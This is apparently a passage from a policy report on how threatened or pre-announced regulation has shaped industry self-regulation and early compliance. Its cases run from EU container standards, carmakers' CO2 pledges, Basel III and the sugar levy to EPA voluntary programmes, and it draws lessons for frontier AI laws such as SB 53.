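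In the mid-1990s, companies that specialised in combining road and rail transport began designing a common box in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had reached a preliminary agreement on a long and a short version. The design held up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in the equivalent international container, and cranes could lift and stack it.

In 2003 the Commission tried to help by proposing to recognise the design as an official European standard, while leaving companies free to use other boxes. But it also hinted at further laws to promote the standard and refused to say what they would contain. Rumours spread of tax incentives for the new box and a ban on other boxes after a few years. The industry believed the threat, partly because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing legislation.

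Hauliers, barge operators and shipping lines had until then mostly left the committee alone, because taking part was expensive and its standard was voluntary. Now they had to assume the standard might become compulsory. Barge operators complained that many of their vessels would fit only three of the wider boxes side by side instead of four, losing a quarter of their capacity. Deep-sea shipping lines persuaded the European Parliament to make the box narrower so that it would fit their ships, which meant it no longer suited pallets. Governments also lost interest, and the Dutch presidency of the Council, where member states vote on EU laws, took the proposal off the agenda after one round of discussion.

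CEN never called a vote on the standard because it had lost majority support. The Commission withdrew its proposal in March 2008. It had also reinterpreted its limits on vehicle size to permit a 45-foot container that the existing rules were phasing out, which made the new container uncompetitive. In a later version of the study, Meyer (2013) attributed both the failure of self-regulation and the looser rule to the threat of law.

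In Meyer's explanation, rival companies want different rules, so they can usually agree on one only in a small group with similar interests. Other companies stay out as long as the rule is voluntary, because they can ignore it. A threat to make it compulsory gives them a reason to join, and the larger group may find no rule that everyone can accept.

A threat of legislation also gives opponents new places to block an agreement. A barge operator without the money or expertise to influence a technical committee could still have its trade association lobby the Parliament and the Council. Politicians paid more attention to who would gain and lose than to the design of the box. By the end, even the Commission had become an obstacle, because officials who opposed the original policy had gained influence there.

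This challenges the assumption that companies mainly want to avoid a law. The road and rail companies may have welcomed a law that imposed their preferred box on everyone else, just as an AI developer may welcome one modelled on its own safety framework.

The case is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appears. The committee had reached only a preliminary agreement in 1997, and the industry still had not adopted the box six years later, so the project may have been failing already. The committee had also been able to agree only because companies that would have borne much of the cost were absent. Bringing them in ended the agreement, but that agreement may have been unfair.

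A container standard is also unusual because its value depends on everyone using the same box. An AI developer can test its models more thoroughly without persuading its rivals to use the same tests. SB 53 avoids much of the conflict by letting each developer write its own framework. A dispute like the container one is more likely under the FRONTIER Act, because an official would set the minimum contents of every developer's policy.

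### The carmakers' carbon dioxide agreement

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. In *Beyond Voluntary*, Milor (2025) studied the negotiations using the archives of the French carmaker PSA, which include papers from ACEA, and concluded that the companies were divided and reluctant. They accepted the agreement because they preferred it to a directive, which the European Parliament could have made stricter. Environmental groups, by contrast, regarded the deal as proof that multinational companies could write their own rules.

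The threat had been building since March 1991, when Germany's environment minister announced a target of 120 grams by 2005. The Commission's environment department then proposed to base an annual road tax partly on carbon dioxide. Member states rejected the idea in 1992, and a new version also failed in 1995. The industry department wanted to work with the carmakers instead, and it steered them into the 1998 deal.

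The archives show companies using voluntary promises to influence the rules that might follow. In 1995 ACEA settled on a 15% cut by 2005 and decided to use the offer only in private lobbying, where it would present 15% as the most the industry could achieve. German carmakers had already promised 25% over a longer period. The following year, PSA and Renault promised an average of 150 grams by 2005, but their cars already averaged about 153 and 160, so PSA had to improve by only 2%. They hurried to announce the promise to influence the European talks before the German approach prevailed.

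These papers are better evidence of motive than interviews given years later, but they come only from the industry. PSA and ACEA had little reason to record how comfortable they found the deal, and the public archives that researchers could use to check Milor's account are still closed.

The results appear in the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010). Japanese and Korean carmakers had made the same promise, with a deadline one year later.

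| Average emissions of new cars, grams per km | 2000 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 | Deadline for 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European carmakers | 169.2 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 2008 |
| Japanese carmakers | 179.6 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 2009 |
| Korean carmakers | 184.2 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 2009 |

The European carmakers missed their target by 12 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations came within 3 grams of theirs, but they had an extra year, during which the financial crisis pushed buyers towards smaller cars. In 2008 all three groups were at almost the same level.

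In February 2007 the European Commission announced a new strategy that included binding limits. *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (European Parliament and Council, 2009) then set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Under the earlier voluntary agreement, the European carmakers' average had fallen by 1.6 grams a year between 2000 and 2006. It fell by 4.9 grams a year over the next three years, before any company had to meet the new limits.

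Some of the early improvement in European cars' fuel economy was probably anticipatory compliance with the EU's coming law on carbon dioxide emissions. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (Transport & Environment, 2009) linked carmakers' new fuel-saving models to the law, but also to record oil prices and new national taxes on carbon dioxide. The European Commission thought the law might have encouraged manufacturers to start preparing, but that the recession and government payments for scrapping old cars might also have contributed. It calculated that by 2009 the industry as a whole had already met the law's first stage, set for 2012. That stage may therefore have required little that carmakers would not have done anyway.

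After relying on voluntary action, Europe reached roughly its original target ten years late. The EU changed its emissions test in the 1990s, which raised measured emissions by about 9%. The German minister's target of 120 grams would have been about 131 on the new test, nearly the same as the limit that became fully binding in 2015. Governments might not have agreed on a law any sooner, though, since they had twice rejected a tax.

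### Credit default swaps and Norway's boardrooms

Some regulatory threats include a numerical target and a deadline. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted banks to move to central clearing for credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The main dealers traded these directly with one another, so the failure of one could endanger the rest. Under central clearing, a clearing house stands between the two sides and takes on the risk that either will fail to pay.

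In February 2009, with the European Commission threatening to legislate, the major swap dealers pledged to begin clearing eligible European contracts through a clearing house in the EU by the end of July. They met the deadline, but the pledge covered only contracts that a clearing house would accept, which left out those that were harder to clear. It also didn't prevent legislation. The United States passed a law requiring the clearing of standardised swaps in 2010, and the EU did the same in 2012, so the dealers' voluntary work helped prepare them for a legal requirement.

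In 2003 Norway's parliament passed a law requiring public limited companies to give each sex about 40% of the seats on their boards, but it would take effect only if companies failed to reach the target voluntarily by July 2005. They fell well short, and the government made the quota compulsory from January 2006. Existing companies had until January 2008 to comply or face dissolution. Nearly all those still subject to the quota then complied, while some others had switched to a legal form that it did not cover.

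Norway's threat was clear and credible, and the requirement was easy to check, yet the voluntary stage failed. A likely reason is free riding, as in the models. Hundreds of companies were involved, so a single company's decision to appoint more women had almost no effect on whether the quota came into force. The dealers, by contrast, were few enough to negotiate together, and each could see whether the others were keeping the promise.

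### Conditions for success

A credible threat is not enough, since the container operators and the Norwegian companies both faced one. The dealers' success suggests that it also helps to have few companies and a specific task that outsiders can check. Frontier AI has few companies. Some of its duties, such as hiring an auditor by a given date, are specific and easy for outsiders to check, but a promise to manage catastrophic risk responsibly is much less so.

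Companies in an industry can reach a deal even when they disagree. The carmakers had more to disagree about than most, because Porsche's cars emitted 76% more carbon dioxide per kilometre than PSA's. They promised an average for the whole association, so they did not have to agree how much each company would contribute. But when the average missed the target, no single company had clearly broken its promise. French carmakers had criticised the earlier German pledge for the same weakness, which they said made it hard to monitor.

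Confidentiality probably helped the carmakers too. Their talks with the Commission left the Parliament little room to intervene, whereas the container proposal went through the Parliament. This fits Meyer's argument that small, closed groups find agreement easier, but it also supports Halfteck's objection to threats, because a government that wants a quick voluntary deal has a reason to exclude people who would ask for a stronger one. If a similar deal on AI involved only the leading developers and a few officials, its speed would be little evidence of whether it was strict enough.

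What happens after the agreement matters at least as much. PVC makers faced little pressure once the threat of legislation had passed, while paper makers had a commercial reason to continue. In Norway the law was already written, so the government could act as soon as companies missed the target. The carmakers' target year was 2008, but the law that replaced their promise became fully binding only in 2015. A legislature that accepts voluntary AI commitments could avoid much of that delay by passing the fallback law at the same time, with a stated test for when it takes effect. The Norwegian example suggests that companies might still fail the test but would then have to comply within a few years.

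These conditions are still guesses from a few episodes that differ in many ways. Besides being few, the dealers had just lived through a financial crisis and may have wanted clearing for their own protection. Norway's quota applied to many companies, but some may have resisted because they disliked it. With one case of each kind, researchers cannot tell which difference mattered.

The choice of cases also favours threats that had visible effects. Researchers write about an industry because it signed an agreement or because an agreement collapsed in an interesting way. If a minister threatens a law and companies ignore the threat until everyone forgets it, researchers have little to study. Successful threats could therefore make up a much larger share of the cases in the literature than of all the threats made.

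Héritier and Eckert's comparison has a related gap because both industries faced a threat and both regulated themselves. It is therefore better evidence of why the results differed than of what would have happened without a threat. The container companies began their work years before the Commission's 2003 threat, which suggests that self-regulation can start without one, although the Commission had been calling for common standards since the 1990s.

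A single good case can still refute a sweeping claim. Meyer's case casts serious doubt on the idea that a credible threat always strengthens self-regulation, and the Norwegian case shows that companies may let a law take effect even when they know exactly how to stop it. We can't tell from either case how often these outcomes occur, or how much safety work an average company does because of a threat.

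## Measured effects of rules announced years in advance

Few rules announced in advance have produced enough data for researchers to compare the covered firms or products with exempt ones, or with their own earlier trends. The best examples are rules on sugar, bank capital, bank trading, lorry engines and woodpecker protection. In the last two cases, people used the advance notice to avoid the rule.

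### Early compliance: sugar and bank capital

On 16 March 2016 the British government announced a levy on soft drinks that would start on 6 April 2018. Manufacturers and importers would pay 24 pence a litre on drinks with more than 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below 5 grams. Fruit juice and milk-based drinks were exempt.

Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, tracked the drinks sold by three supermarket chains, using 209,637 observations from the chains' websites at 85 dates between September 2015 and February 2019. The first column below gives the share of drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar before the announcement. The others give the difference, in percentage points, from what the earlier trend would have produced.

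| Type of drink | Before announcement | 50 days after announcement | 50 days before levy | 50 days after levy began | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drinks the levy could cover | 51.7% | −0.1 | −19.5 | −30.7 | −33.8 |
| Branded | 57.9% | −1.1 | −23.8 | −38.3 | −43.5 |
| Supermarkets' own brands | 34.8% | +2.5 | −11.5 | −12.2 | −9.4 |
| Exempt drinks | 68.1% | +0.6 | −5.8 | −6.9 | −7.9 |

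Almost nothing changed in the first seven weeks. The government did not confirm the rates until February 2017, and new recipes take time to develop. But more than half of the eventual fall had happened by mid-February 2018, when makers still owed nothing extra on sugary drinks. Subtracting the change in exempt drinks leaves an early effect of 13.7 points. Some of the drop between February and May was probably early compliance too, because makers had most likely settled the recipes for drinks on shelves in late May before April.

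Many manufacturers did just enough to avoid the levy. Scarborough and colleagues found a cluster of drinks with between 4.5 and 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres after the levy began. Even so, the average sugar content of drinks the levy could cover fell by 2.13 grams per 100 millilitres, or 38% of its level in late 2015.

The main weakness is that the data begin only six months before the announcement, so a small error in the estimated trend grows into a large one by 2019. Public Health England had also recommended a sugar tax in October 2015, so some companies may already have been responding to the threat of a tax during those six months, which would make the measured effect too small.

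Scarborough and colleagues also counted every drink equally, regardless of sales. They cite Public Health England's finding that average sugar content weighted by sales fell by 29% between 2015 and 2018, so popular drinks must have changed as well. That figure includes any decline that would have happened without the levy. According to *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK*, the government had also challenged the food industry to cut sugar by 20% by 2020, and a large public awareness campaign ran alongside the levy and this challenge.

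Banks prepared early for Basel III, the international standards that regulators agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. Its central measure is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is a bank's shareholder capital (mainly issued shares and retained profits) divided by its risk-weighted assets. A higher ratio lets a bank absorb larger losses before it fails. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from major economies, published the standards in December 2010. They took effect in January 2013, and the requirements rose in steps until 2019, when banks needed a minimum of 4.5% plus a buffer of 2.5%. The largest banks also faced a surcharge.

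Every six months, the committee calculated how much more capital large international banks would need if the full 2019 requirement already applied. The shortfall was €115 billion at the end of 2012 and €57.5 billion six months later, according to The Global Treasurer's *BIS Basel III Monitoring Shows Reduced Capital Shortfalls*. By the end of 2013 it had fallen to €15.1 billion, as Banking Day's *'Most' banks pass Basel III monitoring* reported. A year later the Basel Committee found no shortfall, four years ahead of schedule. By then the average ratio was 11.1%, so many banks had gone well beyond 7%.

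These figures alone do not show that the rule was responsible, because investors had just watched banks collapse and had their own reasons to demand more capital. A better test comes from Japan, which applied the new capital rules only to internationally active banks, from March 2013. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) compares 16 of these banks with 40 domestic ones. Relative to the domestic group, the international banks had raised their total capital ratios by 0.67 percentage points in fiscal 2011 and 0.91 in fiscal 2012. The difference reached 2.74 points in 2018.

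Japanese fiscal years usually end in March, so the 2012 figure may describe balance sheets that banks drew up just as the rule took effect. The 2011 figure is better evidence of early action. But international banks borrow from foreign lenders, who may have pressed them to hold more capital regardless of the rule. The data start in 2010, so they cannot be used to check whether the two groups were already diverging. The committee thought the pattern was consistent with anticipation, but warned that it also made the timing of the reforms' effect hard to identify.

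The committee also studied 193 banks worldwide. A bank that started with a CET1 ratio one percentage point lower than another's gained 0.21 points more within a year of the global announcement, and 0.40 points more within five years. The pattern was stronger when the committee counted from the global announcement than from each country's own proposal, which suggests that many banks started before their national regulators had drafted anything. Some of these gains may have happened anyway, because a bank with an unusually low ratio after a bad year tends to recover.

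Banks had a financial reason to comply early. In the main volume of the evaluation, hosted by the BIS (Bank for International Settlements), the committee found that complying banks paid less for debt and equity, with the greatest saving for those that had started with low ratios. Investors could compare a bank's ratio with the coming requirement, so they could reward a bank for meeting it years early.

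The way banks raise capital also gives them a reason to start early. In *Banks and capital requirements* (2014), Cohen and Scatigna studied 94 large banks and found that most of the improvement in their capital came from retained profits. A bank that relies on profits needs several years, so it cannot wait until the final year. Most of the banks also kept expanding their lending.

Banks responded differently to a shorter deadline in 2011, when European supervisors told a group of them to raise their capital ratios within months. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* compares this group with similar banks that were not given the order. The banks in the group reduced their risk-weighted assets instead of adding equity, and they lent less to companies and households. Europe was then in a debt crisis, which would have made new equity expensive whatever the deadline.

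The last part of Basel III will not apply in full until 2028. By June 2025, the 150 banks in the Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) were about €1 billion short of the capital it will require. This is less impressive than the earlier record because the remaining changes will raise the core capital that large banks need by only 1.7%.

### Less trading, the same risk

The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act that the United States passed in July 2010, was meant to make banks take less risk by restricting them from trading for their own profit and from investing in hedge funds and private equity. Regulators took years to write the details, and banks lobbied over them. As late as 2015, Chung, Korte and colleagues did not expect banks to have to comply fully before 2017 (*Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*).

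Some banks announced early that they were complying with the rule. In *Full compliance?*, Keppo and Korte examine whether they were and what difference it made. Their journal article, *Risk Targeting and Policy Illusions*, compares American banks that the rule affected with those it did not. The affected banks cut their trading books relative to total assets by 2.34% more than the others, but their overall risk did not fall, because they made the returns on their assets riskier. Keppo and Korte also found some evidence that these banks took more risk in their remaining trading and hedged their ordinary banking business less.

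Their explanation is that a bank has a target for its overall risk and makes up elsewhere for any source of risk that it has to give up. Suppose a bank keeps 10% of its assets in trading, where yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%, and 90% in loans, where the figure is 2%. If the two are unrelated, the standard deviation for the whole bank is

√((0.10 × 20)² + (0.90 × 2)²) = 2.69%

If the bank cuts trading to 7% of its assets and moves the money into loans, this falls to 2.33%. But the bank can bring it back to 2.69% by choosing slightly riskier loans, with a standard deviation of 2.47% instead of 2%. A regulator who looked only at the size of the trading book would see it shrink by nearly a third.

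The banks' compliance was more than symbolic, because they shrank the activity that the rule restricted. The announcement did not reduce overall risk, because the rule covered only one source of it.

The comparison is flawed because banks with large trading books were never much like the rest, and the financial crisis and the other parts of Dodd-Frank probably affected them more. A later paper, *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021), used regulators' weekly data on trading profits and found that American banks had large exposures to the stock market before the Volcker Rule and reduced them afterwards. This is evidence against the suggestion that affected banks took more trading risk, and the weekly data measure that risk more directly. It does not contradict the main result, because a bank can trade more safely and still take more risk in its lending.

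### Rushing to beat the rule

Emission standards for lorries usually apply only to new vehicles. An operator that buys shortly before a standard takes effect gets a cheaper engine and can keep using it for the life of the lorry. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins point out in their MIT research brief, *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (2017), that this design, which regulators also use for factories, gives buyers a reason to bring purchases forward.

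A buyer weighs the price increase against the cost of owning a lorry too soon. Suppose the new engine adds $7,000 to the price, and each month of buying early costs an operator $700 in interest and unnecessary wear. Buying just before the rule takes effect then saves money only for operators that had planned to buy less than ten months after it.

The United States tightened its standard for heavy lorries in 2007. *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) found that sales rose by about 31,000 lorries just before the standard took effect and fell by the same amount just after. The matching slump suggests that operators changed when they bought lorries, not how many they bought. Such early purchases can mislead anyone who evaluates a rule by comparing sales before and after it takes effect. With 31,000 extra sales before the date and 31,000 missing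 after it, that comparison would show a fall of 62,000, even if the rule had prevented no sales.

The same thing may have happened a few years earlier, when the Environmental Protection Agency brought forward its 2004 diesel standards. Lam and Bausell (2007) studied North American production from 1992 to 2003 and found that it rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before manufacturers had to comply. They were cautious about attributing the rise to the standards, since buyers may also have been worried about other uncertainties.

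ERM (2022), a consultancy, disagrees, based on a comparison of heavy vehicles with cars and light trucks around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. It found no effect on manufacturing jobs, and its models of sales and production generally did not support early buying, although a few of the effects were statistically significant. Jobs are a weak test, because a factory can meet a brief rush without hiring, but the sales results are a more serious objection. Cars are an imperfect comparison, since demand for lorries depends on freight, but a large and regular rush should still have been visible. Early buying may have occurred only before the standards that added most to the price.

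The Endangered Species Act has given American landowners a similar opportunity. It bans them from damaging a listed species' habitat, but only on land where the species lives, so the owner of a pine forest can legally cut it down before any protected birds arrive. Each owner faces some chance that the rule will one day apply to their land, rather than a fixed date when it binds everyone.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied this choice in North Carolina, where the red-cockaded woodpecker lives. The bird usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Under federal guidelines from 1985, an owner whose land held a colony had to protect 60 to 300 acres. Protecting 200 acres meant giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000.

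Lueck and Michael used surveys of 1,199 forest plots from 1984 and 1990. They measured the risk of regulation by the number of woodpecker colonies nearby, and controlled for the trees' age, species and value and the quality of the site. The chance that an owner would fell a 50-year-old stand in those six years was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171. Owners near many colonies also felled their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger.

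That average probably reflects large changes by a few owners. Lueck and Michael calculated that if one owner in ten felled at 40 years instead of 70, the average felling age would fall by three years. Forty-year-old pines are about the youngest in which the woodpeckers will nest, so an owner who always fells at that age leaves them almost nowhere to live.

The study compares different places at one time, and the colonies were concentrated in the Sandhills, where forestry may differ in ways that the surveys did not record. The number of colonies within five miles, which ought to matter most, had no statistically significant effect. Lueck and Michael suggested that some of the nearest plots were already under restriction, so their owners could not log them.

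In a later study, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early felling in the 1990s. The government had eased the rule by then. It drafted guidance in 1992 that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and from 1995 it offered agreements under which owners who protected their existing birds would face no new restrictions if more arrived. If these changes explain the difference, owners had felled early because of what the rule would cost them, not because of the birds themselves.

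Publishing a map of where a rule may apply can prompt people to act early, just as announcing a date can. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that after the government published a map of a protected species' habitat, owners of the mapped land developed it about a year sooner. The price of that land also fell, which suggests that buyers expected restrictions.

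### What separates the cases

| Rule | What it measures | Date known in advance? | Does earlier activity escape? | Main early response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks levy | Grams of sugar | Yes | No, old recipes pay too | Less sugar |
| Basel III | Capital ratio | Yes, in steps | No, old loans count too | More capital |
| Volcker Rule | Trading and fund investments | Only roughly | No | Less trading, same overall risk |
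| 2007 lorry standard | Engine emissions | Yes | Yes, for the lorry's life | Early purchases |
| Woodpecker protection | Whether birds are present | No | Yes, until the trees are old again | Early felling |

The exemption for earlier activity seems to matter most. The lorry standard and the soft drinks levy both had a firm date and a measurable target, but people responded to them in opposite ways. A lorry from 2006 stayed exempt for as long as it ran. Launching an old recipe in 2017 gave a drinks company no such protection, because every litre it produced after April 2018 would be subject to the levy. The company could have stockpiled sugary drinks, but only enough to postpone the cost for a few months.

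Long-term investments strengthen the response to an announced rule, whether its exemptions encourage early compliance or avoidance. Capital takes years to build up, so banks that could not escape the requirement had to start early. Lorries and forests last for years, so there is more to gain from acting before the rule applies to them. Regulators often exempt existing equipment because it would be expensive to replace, but this is also the equipment that companies have most reason to buy early.

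A fixed date helps companies plan, but it also lets them know how long they have to act before the rule binds. Removing the date would not prevent a rush, since the landowners had no date and felled their trees anyway. A rule that tightens in steps, as Basel III did, gives companies less reason to rush at any single moment and lets them spread the cost of complying.

A measurable target lets a company know when it has done enough and lets outsiders reward it for getting there early. But the company may improve the measurement and nothing else. Sugar was a good target because the sugar itself caused the harm, while the size of a trading book was a worse one because banks could take the same risk in other ways.

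A graduated charge rewards partial progress. Under the levy, a manufacturer that cut a drink's sugar from 10 grams to 7 would save 6 pence a litre, and one that cut it to 4.9 would save the full 24. A ban on drinks above 5 grams would not have rewarded a cut to 7. But the levy gave no further reward for going from 4.9 grams to 3, which explains why drinks clustered just under the limit. Banks paid no such charge, although lower funding costs had a similar effect if investors rewarded each improvement in the ratio.

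Five rules are too few to separate these influences properly. The soft drinks levy had nearly every feature that favours early compliance, so its success does not show which features a regulator could safely leave out.

### Safety frameworks and limits on risk

A duty to publish a safety framework, like the one in SB 53, has a fixed date and a requirement that outsiders can partly check. It applies to the company, not to a particular product, so a developer gains nothing by acting before the date. Writing a framework also needs no long-lived investment, so a company can easily do it early or leave it until the final months. Judging by the levy, most developers will probably publish on time, but many will probably stay close to the legal minimum because SB 53 offers no graduated reward for doing more.

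A duty to limit the risk from AI models would be harder to design because there is no agreed unit for that risk. Lawmakers would have to use a substitute, such as training compute or a score on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer could then do what the banks did under the Volcker Rule. For example, if the law restricted only public releases, the company might make more use of its riskiest models internally. A graduated charge would not help, because it would also need a unit of risk.

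If such a duty exempted models already on the market, the reward for rushing would usually be smaller than for lorries, because developers replace their models much sooner. The exception is a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a model released the day before the rule took effect would escape it permanently. Lawmakers could remove most of the incentive to rush by covering every model a company still offers, as Basel III covered old loans, but that would not reach copies already downloaded. A long notice period therefore gives developers more time to release downloadable models that the rule is meant to stop.

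## Evaluations of voluntary environmental programmes

The soft drinks levy and Basel III gave companies a date to plan around, but many regulatory threats have no date. From the early 1990s, the American and Canadian governments invited companies to cut pollution voluntarily. Some joined in the hope that no law would follow, though they could not know whether or when one might come.

The threat of regulation behind voluntary environmental programmes was often weak. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* points out that governments mostly use such programmes for pollutants they do not yet regulate, where legislation may be hard to obtain. Researchers who want to study a strong threat therefore have to seek out programmes that had one. For example, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014) examines a programme for metal finishers partly because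 the regulatory threat there was credible.

The American programmes are unusually easy to check because, since 1987, factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory, whether or not they join a voluntary programme. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used these compulsory reports because earlier research had found that voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts were biased in the reporting companies' favour.

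### How selection misleads a simple comparison

Suppose that 50 of 100 factories have already ordered equipment that will cut their emissions by 40%, while the other 50 will cut theirs by 10%. A government then launches a voluntary programme that has no effect. If 40 of the factories with new equipment join, along with 10 of the others, members will cut their emissions by 34% on average and non-members by 16%. The programme will appear to have cut members' emissions by an extra 18 percentage points.

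Selection can also make a useful programme look ineffective. Companies with poor records may have the most to gain from a badge, so the members may be those that find it hardest to improve.

A threat of regulation may also lead companies that never join a programme to cut pollution. If so, the gap between members and non-members measures only the additional effect of joining.

Most researchers who study these programmes estimate how likely each company was to join, given its size, record and location, and then adjust the comparison of pollution between members and non-members for that likelihood. The adjustment is most convincing when some factor influenced the decision to join without directly affecting pollution, but such factors are hard to find.

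### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It wanted releases to fall from their 1988 level by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The EPA eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Those that joined had to file a plan but faced no penalty for missing its targets.

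Innes and Sam (2008) report the official results in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 52% between 1990 and 1996, compared with 25% for other chemicals in the inventory. Participants' releases fell by 59.3% and non-participants' by 42.9%.

Even on these figures, joining explains only a modest part of the drop. Participants accounted for 58.8% of the releases in 1990, and their releases fell by 59.3%. If their releases had fallen only as fast as everyone else's, the total would still have dropped by 42.9%. On this simple comparison, joining explains 0.588 × (59.3 − 42.9) = 9.6 percentage points of the 52% drop.

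Researchers who adjusted for selection reached very different answers.

| Study | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon (1999) | Releases lower by less than 19% |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2007) | None, after accounting for changes over time |
| Innes and Sam (2008) | Releases lower by more than 45% |
| Bi and Khanna (2012) | Faster reductions, but the effect shrinks when the data record only whether the company joined |

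*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) found that chemical companies joined the program partly for public recognition and partly to avoid the possible costs of liability and of complying with mandatory rules. The table gives the paper's estimate as reported by Innes and Sam, who also describe the 2007 study by Vidovic and Khanna.

Innes and Sam followed 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995. They estimated that the programme cut participants' releases by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. This is hard to reconcile with the raw figures in their sample, where releases fell between 1991 and 1995 by an average of 50% for participants and 34% for non-participants. If joining accounted for 45 points, participants would have cut very little without the programme, while companies outside it cut by a third. The figures are not strictly comparable,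 because the 45% gives large polluters more weight, but the estimate clearly depends heavily on the correction for selection.

Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found that participants reduced their releases significantly faster. An earlier draft, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, discussed other explanations for the headline fall in releases. Measuring from 1988 gave the programme credit for cuts that companies had made before it existed. The draft also cited Gamper-Rabindran (2006), *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, for the possibility that some of the chemicals may have gone to recyclers. A factory that sends its used solvent to a recycler can report lower releases without using less solvent.

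Companies also knew that stricter air pollution rules were coming, because Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 and told the EPA to write standards for hazardous air pollutants. Some of the cuts the EPA credited to 33/50 may therefore have been early compliance with these standards. The standards applied mainly to large sources, and participants in Innes and Sam's sample released nearly eight times as much as non-participants, weighted by toxicity. The coming rules could therefore explain part of the difference in cuts between the two groups, as well as part of the overall fall in releases.

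Innes and Sam also found that companies were about 12 percentage points more likely to join if they had recently faced an enforcement action, even though the EPA had officially said that participation would not affect enforcement. By 1995, joining had reduced the number of inspections at a participant's factories by roughly a quarter to a third, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%.

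If that is right, much of the pressure behind 33/50 came from inspectors enforcing existing laws. A company could earn the inspectors' goodwill immediately, without having to predict whether Congress would act. This would make 33/50 weaker evidence about the effect of threatened laws than it first appears.

There was also some sign that companies joined to forestall regulation. They were more likely to join if they operated in states where a larger share of residents belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Fear of boycotts might explain this, as it might the similar finding by Maxwell and colleagues, but the association remained when Innes and Sam controlled for whether an industry was a boycott target.

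### Responsible Care

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in response to the American chemical industry's loss of public trust. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990, 58% of Americans had an unfavourable view of the industry. Responsible Care had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, and the association made participation a condition of membership.

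The codes required certain procedures but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

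King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Members of the programme started out dirtier than similar companies and did not catch up. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members.

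The stronger claim, that Responsible Care slowed its members' environmental improvement, is less well supported. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference in relative performance was no longer statistically significant. That test has little statistical power because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them appear to pollute more.

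Responsible Care could have helped in a way that makes it look worse when members are compared with non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. But in that case, members would have been protected from criticism while non-members made more of the extra reductions.

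The industry tightened the programme. In 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted an industry representative as saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification.

### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

American electric utilities had a clearer political reason to volunteer. In 1993 President Bill Clinton promised to return greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his officials were considering tradable limits. The utilities' trade associations negotiated a voluntary programme, the Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy, which told them that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary. Each utility chose its own target and could leave without penalty.

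*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) followed 132 large investor-owned utilities and separated those that signed at the launch ceremony from those that signed later.

| | Early joiners | Late joiners | Never joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of utilities | 62 | 21 | 49 |
| When they signed | March 1995 | Late 1995 to 1998 | Never |
| Earlier spending on air pollution controls, allowing for other differences | Highest | Lowest | In between |
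| Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity by 2000, relative to those that never joined | 14.1% lower | No significant difference | |

The reduction for early and late joiners together was 1.6%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so an evaluation of only the whole programme would not have shown the early joiners' improvement.

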